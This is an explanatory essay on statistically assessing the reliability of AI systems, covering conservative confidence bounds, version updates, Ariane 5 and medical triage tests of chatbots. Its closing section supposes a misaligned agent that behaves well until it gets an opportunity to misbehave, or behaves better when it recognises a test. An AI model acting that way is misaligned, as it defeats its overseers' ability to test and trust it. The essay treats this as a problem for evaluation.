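With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls sharply as tests without a failure accumulate. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands would probably not get through a million independent tests without failing, so a perfect score begins to suggest that something is wrong with the tests. They may all be easy, or the program that checks the answers may be missing errors. Both are realistic for AI services, where many users ask the same simple questions and an automated grader can repeat its mistakes. Believing instead that failures alternate with successes has no noticeable effect on the result.

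The collapse is a worst case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that it does not happen if the assessor assigns some probability to the software being free of faults. If that probability is 70% and the probability of clustering is 5%, confidence levels off at about 93%. The paper also finds that a long record with a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than a perfect one, because such a record shows that the tests can detect failures and that failures do not cluster. An operator that advertises a perfect record should therefore be able to show that its checks would have caught an error.

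### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Even a cautious method can give an overconfident answer if the log is too coarse. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad studied a driverless car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the two kinds of failure together occur in no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a looser bound.

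While the monitor has no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. Then, after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, it fails once and the assessor's confidence drops. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore it depends on what the assessor knows:

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, type unknown | About 10¹⁰ |
| The type, and that neither type can be rarer than 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |
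| The type, but no lower limit for each type separately | No finite number is enough |

Knowing more about a failure can make recovery harder. If the failure was a missed hazard, a sceptic can believe that good monitors fail almost entirely through false alarms, which would make a single miss strong evidence of a bad monitor. An assessor whose log contains only the word "failure" cannot take that possibility into account, so the supposed worst case is too mild by a factor of about 1,000 or more.

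As a remedy, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the confidence separately for each type, or mix of types, that the failures could have been and use the lowest result. Their numbers are illustrative and far beyond those in any real log. The analysis assumes that decisions are independent and that every failure is labelled correctly, which is hard to guarantee. If a car brakes and doesn't crash, analysts have to reconstruct whether it would have crashed without braking. A hospital's log could have the same gap if it recorded "wrong dose" without recording whether the dose was too high or too low.

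### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Counting passes and failures discards information when the system is a language model, because a tester can ask it the same question thousands of times. A query that gets a safe answer in one test may still get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Small chances add up over many queries, so if each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%.

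Their method estimates how bad the worst query will be in a large deployment. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large *n*

−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) ≈ α + β log *n*

so the transformed values should lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can forecast the worst of 100,000.

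They tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

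This is much more than the 3/*n* rule gives from the same test, since 900 answers without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 300. It is still coarse for safety engineering, where each safety integrity level spans a factor of ten, so even a forecast that counts as accurate here could be off by a whole level. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they warn that fitting only ten points makes the result sensitive to which queries the test happens to include.

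Later researchers have questioned what the method measures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that Jones and colleagues, to save computation, measured harm by the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Many other outputs can also be harmful. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. They regard the two kinds of variation as complementary problems.

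Much of the newer work estimates the probability of a rare failure directly. In importance sampling, testers draw answers from an altered model that fails often, then weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that a version of importance sampling that searches for risky inputs beat extrapolation from a small model's internal scores, and that both beat plain sampling. Pernice and Aranguri report that Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling requires.

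Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests and extrapolated to estimate how often the original would. They tested this method on prompts that the original had refused 100 times out of 100. It identified the prompts that would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples. The trend they extrapolated is a pattern observed in one small model, and they say it may not hold elsewhere.

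If a thirtyfold saving carried over to tasks like dosing, testers would need to grade 1,000 answers instead of 30,000. But they would still have to define the bad behaviour in advance and be able to recognise it. That is feasible for a request the model should refuse, much harder for a plausible wrong dose, and impossible for a kind of error nobody has thought to look for.

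## What carries over when the use or the model changes

A clean record supports a bound on future failures only while the system keeps receiving the same kinds of input in the same proportions, which engineers call its operational profile. If a hospital moves its dosing assistant from routine pharmacy work to the emergency department, the same software will receive different questions, and the old failure rate may no longer apply.

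### How the mix of inputs sets the failure rate

Let *tᵢ* be the share of demands that are of kind *i*, and *qᵢ* the chance that the system fails on a demand of that kind. Then

probability of failure on demand = Σ *tᵢ* × *qᵢ*

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) applies this sum to compare two uses of the same system. Suppose the dosing assistant gets 0.1% of routine questions wrong and 20% of urgent ones.

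| Share of urgent questions | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.2 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 10% |

The failure rate rises more than eightyfold from the top row to the bottom, although the assistant is the same. A pharmacist who grades 1,000 answers in the first setting will see about one urgent question, and the assistant has an 80% chance of getting it right, so the sample would probably not reveal the problem.

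The sum also gives an upper limit on the new failure rate. If no kind of input becomes more than *r* times as common, no term in the sum grows more than *r*-fold, so the new rate is at most *r* times the old one. With *r* = 2, the 0.12% could rise to at most 0.24%. In the move to the emergency department, urgent questions become 500 times as common, so the limit is 60%, which is too high to be useful.

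If a kind of input never occurred in the old use, *r* has no finite value, and the old record sets no limit on how often the system will fail on that input. Only the input's rarity then limits how much it can add to the overall failure rate. If it makes up 1% of demands, it can add at most one percentage point, even if the system fails on it every time. GenAI.mil's record comes mostly from office work, so even a long record with few failures sets no limit on how often the same models would choose the wrong target.

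A poor record can also carry over to a new use. If an assistant gets 5% of routine questions wrong, it will fail on at least 2.5% of demands in any use where half the questions are of that kind. A poor overall failure rate is much weaker evidence if it isn't broken down by type of question. The assistant that fails on 10% of demands in the emergency department would fail on only 0.1% in a clinic with no urgent questions.

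These calculations assume that *qᵢ* stays the same within each kind of input. It may change if most urgent questions concerned adults in the old use and infants in the new one. Assessors have to decide how finely to divide the inputs, and very fine divisions leave too few cases in each kind. Ladkin and Littlewood give the extreme case of an operating system for which one input is everything it receives between start-up and shutdown. Such inputs almost never repeat, and neither do long conversations with a chatbot.

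Good logs help assessors calculate a separate rate for each software version and set of conditions. Salako and Muhammad describe an ideal log for a driverless car, which stores each decision with the software version and the conditions, such as a dry urban road by day. But engineers don't always know which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

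### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into its flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as that of a unit already flying on Ariane 4.

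The fault lay in a function that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart a countdown quickly if they had to halt it in the last few seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

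The function calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. The software had no protection against this, and the unit's computer shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

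Engineers had looked for conversions that might fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values within range. They were right for Ariane 4. Its clean record depended on a trajectory that could not produce the dangerous value, so more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault. In the sum above, that kind of input had a share of zero on Ariane 4, but an ordinary Ariane 5 flight produced it, and the software was certain to fail on it.

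A test on the ground would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5's inertial reference unit. The project's partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In 1992 the project also decided to use simulated units in its system-wide tests, partly because it considered the real ones fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that "previous use on Ariane 4" had validated such equipment. The corrective measures included switching off the unit's alignment function after lift-off and simulating real trajectories on its electronics, according to the European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996).

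The Board also concluded that a written statement of the unit's limits would have exposed the mismatch. The developer of a language model would struggle to write such a statement, because there is no known numerical limit beyond which the model's answers become wrong.

### What a clean record in one setting is worth in another

Discarding all earlier records whenever the use or the model changes would waste evidence. Salako and colleagues note that IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past operation only if the system and its operating conditions were identical. They think it is reasonable to consider this too strict, since small changes seldom reduce reliability radically. It is difficult, however, to decide how much weight the old evidence should still have.

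Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a method for this, based on conservative Bayesian inference. Their example is a driverless car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. For each season the unknown is the chance that the car fails in a randomly drawn driving scenario. The assessor starts with these beliefs:

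- For each season, an 80% chance that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 10,000.
- A 90% chance that summer is no worse than winter. Weather and traffic data could support this belief, and in the example dangerous conditions make up 9% of scenarios in summer and 14% in winter.

The assessor wants to be confident that the summer failure probability is no more than 1 in 1,000. The calculation weights every possible pair of winter and summer failure probabilities by how plausible the pair was beforehand and how likely it was to produce the clean records in both seasons. The confidence is the share of the total weight on pairs that meet the summer target. The method gives the lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs.

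Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 84.4% after 200 failure-free summer scenarios with no winter record, and about 89.9% if there are also 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one. These figures come from a numerical illustration that involved no actual driving, and the ratio would change with the starting beliefs.

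The benefit levels off because of the assessor's 10% doubt about the comparison. A sceptic can assign that 10% to the possibility that the car is safe in winter but just misses the target in summer. Such a car would also have a clean winter record, so the record is no evidence against this possibility. It is evidence only against the car being bad in both seasons, and once that has been all but ruled out, more winter driving adds almost nothing.

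It can even do harm. The table shows the result of putting the same beliefs and the same 200 clean summer scenarios into the worst-case formula that Salako and colleagues derived for this type of problem.

| Clean winter scenarios | Worst-case confidence in the summer target |
|---|---|
| 500 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 2,200 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 76% |
| 30,000 | 29% |

The 85% for 1,000 winter scenarios is lower than the 89.9% reported in the 2026 paper, although the stated beliefs match. An assessor should resolve that difference before relying on either figure.

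Confidence falls in the lower rows because a long winter record without failures suggests that the car is very reliable in winter, and none of the stated beliefs rules out a car that is almost perfect in winter and inadequate in summer. A car that failed in 1 winter scenario in 10,000, for example, would have only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience seldom supports such a difference between seasons. They answer that the assessor should then add a belief that excludes it and support that belief with evidence. For the car, the evidence might be an engineering analysis showing that the same faults would cause failures in both seasons.

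### When the new version is thought to be better

The car's software stayed the same in that example, but AI services often change theirs. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what an old system's record can support about its replacement if the assessor has some confidence that the replacement is no worse.

Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old version fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The table shows the highest average failure probability the new version could have, consistent with the assessor's beliefs, depending on how many tests the new version has passed without a failure.

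| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No tests | 10 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 48 | 1 in 585 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 91 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a good record for the old version supports little without tests of the new one, because a sceptic can suppose that the doubtful 10% is the chance that the new version fails every time. Ten tests without a failure make that very unlikely. But no number of such tests brings the figure below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor has expressed no belief that the old version was any better than that. A stronger claim would require more detailed knowledge of the old version.

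Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to carry over everything the assessor believes about the old version to the new one and then update it with new tests, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the assessor initially expects the old version to fail on about 1 demand in 1,000. After 100,000 tests of the new version without a failure, this method gives an average failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the cautious calculation gives 26 in a million. The gap arises because the improvement may have turned very bad versions into mediocre ones, which can pass many more tests before they fail, so a clean series of tests removes less doubt than it would under the first method.

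How confident we are that a system has improved should depend on what changed. Adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system gives strong grounds for confidence, because the new system should fail only on demands where the old one also failed. A bug fix gives somewhat weaker grounds, since fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Better development methods give grounds for expecting improvement in general, but any one system built with them may turn out badly. Littlewood and colleagues add that a new component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system worse, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs.

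### Updates that break correct answers

A new language model resembles the safety monitor least, because retraining can change its answer to any question. The new model may therefore make errors that the old model did not.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effect of upgrading models that judge how well a document matches a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had got right. This loss also varied with the prompt. In an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, it was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

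An update that breaks only a small percentage of a system's correct answers can still replace most of its errors with new ones. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 93% but breaks 5.7% of the answers that used to be right. Those broken answers make up about 5.1% of all answers, and 7% of all answers are now wrong, so nearly three-quarters of the new version's errors are on questions the old version answered correctly. A hospital that had learned to send infants' doses to a pharmacist, because the old version got those wrong, might now be checking the wrong doses.

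*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looks for ways to predict which correct answers an update will turn wrong, by comparing successive versions of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, one model correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main comparisons, yet on one set of programming problems, every new version failed at least 8% of those its predecessor had solved.

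The newer model's confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions. On harder mathematics and programming, measures of how far the two versions disagreed helped more often, but no single signal worked everywhere. Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, in only one of the three cases they highlight. Larger models with a reasoning mode may behave differently, but the Gemini results suggest that the basic problem is not confined to small models.

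### Pinned versions and planned changes

Customers can compare two versions only if they know when one replaces the other. Many AI services let customers pin a version, which means requesting a fixed release by its full name instead of using a general name that the provider can switch to a newer release. DeepSeek kept the general name "deepseek-chat" in service for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A record collected under that name over those months would combine results from several systems.

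*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about such changes. All nine give their releases versioned names, but only five document names that customers can pin, and only two list the releases their general names currently point to. Even a pinned name may cover only part of the system. Companies can also change the model's standing instructions, the safety filters, how requests are routed or the numerical precision of the calculations. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, for example, made answers worse without any change to the model.

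None of the nine offers outsiders a way to check that the system answering their requests is the one described in its published safety tests. Such a check is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, which customers can use to confirm that nothing has changed. Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and ordinary access, so they measured disclosure and not how often the systems behaved differently from the ones tested.

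*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives some idea of how often changes happen. For more than four months, the researchers sent hourly requests to 189 access points run by ten providers and watched for shifts in the probabilities the models gave to their first word or word fragment. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 access points, about 15% of those tracked. All but three involved models whose weights are public, where customers might expect more stability. The method detects changes, but not whether the answers got better or worse.

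Pinning a model version also works only until the provider withdraws it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, although Amazon's cloud platform listed it until 10 September. A hospital that had gathered evidence on that model could keep using it a little longer by switching hosts, but would then have to check whether the new host ran it the same way.

Pinning does give customers time to test the replacement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they set up "compatibility gates", automatic checks that hold back any update falling short of set safety and performance standards until someone has reviewed it. Testing for such a gate can take a lot of expert time. If the old model's record can't be used as evidence for the new one, each update needs another 3,000 clean answers to show SIL 3 per demand with 95% confidence, and experts would need about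 250 hours to grade them.

Rules for planned changes try to settle beforehand which changes need that much work. Abraham and Bucknall find that existing frameworks rely on terms such as "substantial modification" and rarely tie them to a measurable change in behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines give a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training and leaves out many changes to filters, instructions and routing. They propose three triggers instead:

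| What changes | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Ability or refusals shift beyond a set threshold, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| The company alters a component such as a filter, the routing or the standing instructions | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

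The thresholds are still only illustrative, and a company could tune its system to do well on the fixed prompts while its behavior drifts on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly and keeping some secret, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

For safety-critical use, any such rule also has to account for how serious the broken answers are. If a hospital refused every update that broke a correct answer, it would probably never update, and would keep all the errors that newer versions had fixed. An update that introduces 20 harmless errors and corrects one tenfold overdose may well be worth installing, but the hospital can know that only if its tests include enough questions where an overdose is possible.

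## How AI performance differs between routine and high-stakes cases

A hospital can test an AI system on emergencies instead of extrapolating from how it handles routine questions. Medical researchers have run such tests because they can write cases whose correct urgency or diagnosis they already know. In some tests, AI systems did much worse on high-stakes cases than on routine ones, and in others they did far better than doctors.

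### ChatGPT Health on emergencies and milder cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, or advice on how urgently a patient needs care, for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They had written 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests. They gave the chatbot each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, the opinions of friends or family, and obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency from clinical guidelines and agreed closely.

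Half of the 60 cases had a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

Across all 480 answers, the chatbot was right 66% of the time. It would have looked excellent if tested only on cases of intermediate severity. Its errors on the mildest cases were less dangerous than those on emergencies, because it usually suggested an unneeded appointment and never sent those patients to an emergency department. In 33 of the 64 emergency answers, it told a patient who needed emergency care to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

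The emergency figure rests on only two conditions. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In some of the asthma answers, it identified a warning sign in the blood results but dismissed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it did not underestimate the urgency in any of 128 answers. Combining the two sets of answers would lower the rate of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises textbook emergencies but does worse when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

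Remarks from friends or family also influenced the advice. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13% of answers when someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, compared with 3% when nobody had. But nearly all the shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable.

A more serious problem was that the banner directing people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 case descriptions. It appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for one who had not. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the description contained no test results, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal results. A log of the banners shown would not include the cases where one should have appeared but didn't.

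An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". In Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also said that only a limited number of people could use the product so far, but Ramaswamy and colleagues write that it had already reached millions.

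The objection has some force, because the researchers made the chatbot choose one of four letters without asking any questions. They reply that their clear case descriptions were, if anything, easier to assess than what real patients would type. They tested only one product, running on a small version of GPT-5, over three days in January, so their percentages do not describe current models.

### A retest with other answer formats

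Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health. They varied the wording of each case and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same. A doctor checked the versions rewritten in a patient's language. When a model answered in prose, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each converted its main recommendation to the four-level scale. Both were among the six models, so they also judged their own answers. In the table, a missed emergency is an answer scored below "emergency department now" on one of the same four asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

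| Case wording | Form of answer | Accuracy on all cases | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's language | Prose | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's language | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

The rate of missed emergencies tripled between the first row and the third, although the patients' conditions were identical. All the missed emergencies in the third row were scored as "within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department at once if a reading was high or the symptoms returned, but the scale has no level for that advice. In 60% of all the prose answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and a single-turn test cannot show what would have happened next.

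The retest therefore gives little support to 52% as a general rate of missed emergencies, but it doesn't show that the models are safe either. A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe, though one doctor's ratings of a small, deliberately difficult sample are not enough to establish safety. The models also produced a new answer for each format, so some of the variation may come from differences in the advice, not just in the scoring.

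The asthma case without test results was a problem in every format. Even with the original prompt, the six models sent that patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 attempts. The three physicians in the original study had called the case an emergency, but the doctor who reviewed the retest thought care within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate. Researchers can't calculate an error rate for such cases until doctors agree on which answers are wrong.

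*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British comparison, reported a better result for general chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini sent patients to the emergency department in all five emergency cases, including sepsis and a pulmonary embolism. NHS 111 Online, the health service's own symptom checker, recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth case, a form of glaucoma that can quickly destroy sight. But with only five cases, the chatbots' result is consistent, at the 95% level, with a system that misses up to 45% of similar emergencies.

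### The Epic sepsis model

Wide use in hospitals does not guarantee good performance on dangerous cases, as an older example shows. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model that regularly scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a conventional statistical model, not a chatbot, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them involving sepsis.

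They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic's own documents reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 |
| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the dangerous cases are a small minority. The sepsis model classified about 80% of hospital stays correctly, but it missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it. Because most patients do not develop sepsis, a program that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93% of the stays.

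Michigan was only one hospital system, and its researchers defined the start of sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap. Epic also objected that hospitals are meant to adjust the model before using it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended training it on each hospital's own patients before use. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders gives little early warning.

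### Microsoft's system on very hard diagnoses

Some AI systems do best, relative to doctors, on the cases that doctors find hardest. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In MAI-DxO, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests, debate possible diagnoses and weigh what each further test would add against its cost.

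The hardest cases were 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives these results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% |
| Journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The system did about equally well on both sets of cases, whereas the doctors did noticeably worse on the journal cases. A case that is hard for doctors is therefore not necessarily hard for an AI system. Microsoft tried models from several companies and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Much of the improvement came from these stronger models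 rather than from how Microsoft combined them. Yet OpenAI's ChatGPT was down for nearly eight hours in the summer of 2026 by the company's own count, so frequent outages do not show that a company's models have poor judgement.

The comparison is less favourable to AI than it first appears, because the doctors were generalists working alone. In a real hospital, such cases would usually go to specialists or a team. The simulation also "did not establish patient outcomes", according to EconoTimes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Those outcomes depend on whether someone acts on a correct diagnosis in time and on whether an incorrect one is harmless or fatal.

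Simulated patients also give information in an orderly way, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or get worse while waiting for a test. When Microsoft presented an earlier version of the system, it acknowledged that the cases came from curated records, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*.

The journal selects cases because they are unusual, so they also can't show how often the system would raise a false alarm by suspecting a rare disease in someone with a common one. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease, and the system detects it 83% of the time but wrongly suspects it in 1% of the other patients. In 100,000 patients, it would find 83 true cases and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. The emergency department cases are closer to everyday practice,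 but they are simulations too. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide better evidence on all of these points.

### Whether average accuracy predicts accuracy on emergencies

Buyers often have only a model's average score and want to know whether the model with the best average is also the safest in an emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues provide some evidence from a smaller experiment. They gave five models 17 new medical scenarios with the original study's strict instructions. They also tested each model 25 times on an asthma emergency, using both letter and prose answers.

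| Model | Accuracy on all scenarios | Asthma emergency, letter answers | Asthma emergency, prose answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

When the models answer with a letter, their ranking on the emergency case is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on average accuracy (rank correlation −0.97, where −1 is a perfect reversal). The model with the highest average accuracy never sent the patient in that case to the emergency department.

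The table covers only five models and one scenario, which the researchers examined closely because it had caused trouble, so it does not show that better models are generally worse in emergencies. The relation disappears when the models answer in prose, because every model succeeded every time. On the experiment's ketoacidosis scenario, all five models were right in all 75 trials under the strict instructions, so differences in their average scores again did not predict differences in performance.

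The larger retest shows the same pattern. Removing the letter format from the original prompt lowered average accuracy across all 60 cases by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance, but it doubled the share of missed emergencies. Only four of the 60 cases were emergencies, so they had little effect on the average, and a hospital that monitored only the average would not notice the increase in missed emergencies.

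A model's overall error rate limits its error rate on emergencies only if the overall rate is lower than the share of cases that are emergencies. If emergencies make up 1% of cases, a model with an overall error rate of 0.1% gets at most a tenth of them wrong. But a model with an overall error rate of 1% could get every emergency wrong and everything else right. Triage models make far more errors than that, so their overall error rates set no useful limit on how often they get emergencies wrong.

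The direction of the errors also depended on the kind of case. When models answered the rewritten cases in prose, there were 76 judgements that the advice was too urgent and 34 that it was not urgent enough for cases with test results. For cases with symptoms only, there were 94 judgements that it was too urgent and 103 that it was not urgent enough. People at home seldom have laboratory results, so a chatbot tested mainly on complete records could appear more cautious in testing than it is in use.

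Testing a model directly on emergencies is far more informative than an average over all cases, but the tests must cover many different emergencies. Repeating one asthma case 1,000 times would measure the model's answer to that case very precisely but show almost nothing about how it handles strokes.

### When a model's opportunities change

In all of these tests, a system fails because a case is difficult or the format is awkward. A capable AI agent might also behave differently because it gains a new opportunity, such as access to the internet or control of other computers. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could behave well for a long time because it had no chance to do otherwise during ordinary work.

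Even a long record of ordinary use is weak evidence against that possibility. Suppose an agent completes a million tasks without misbehaving, but only one task in 100,000 gave it an opportunity to misbehave. The record contains only 10 relevant trials, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that the agent misuses an opportunity is about 26%. An agent that misuses one opportunity in ten would have a 35% chance of producing the same record. Testers can create more opportunities, but that helps only if the agent doesn't behave better because it recognises the test.

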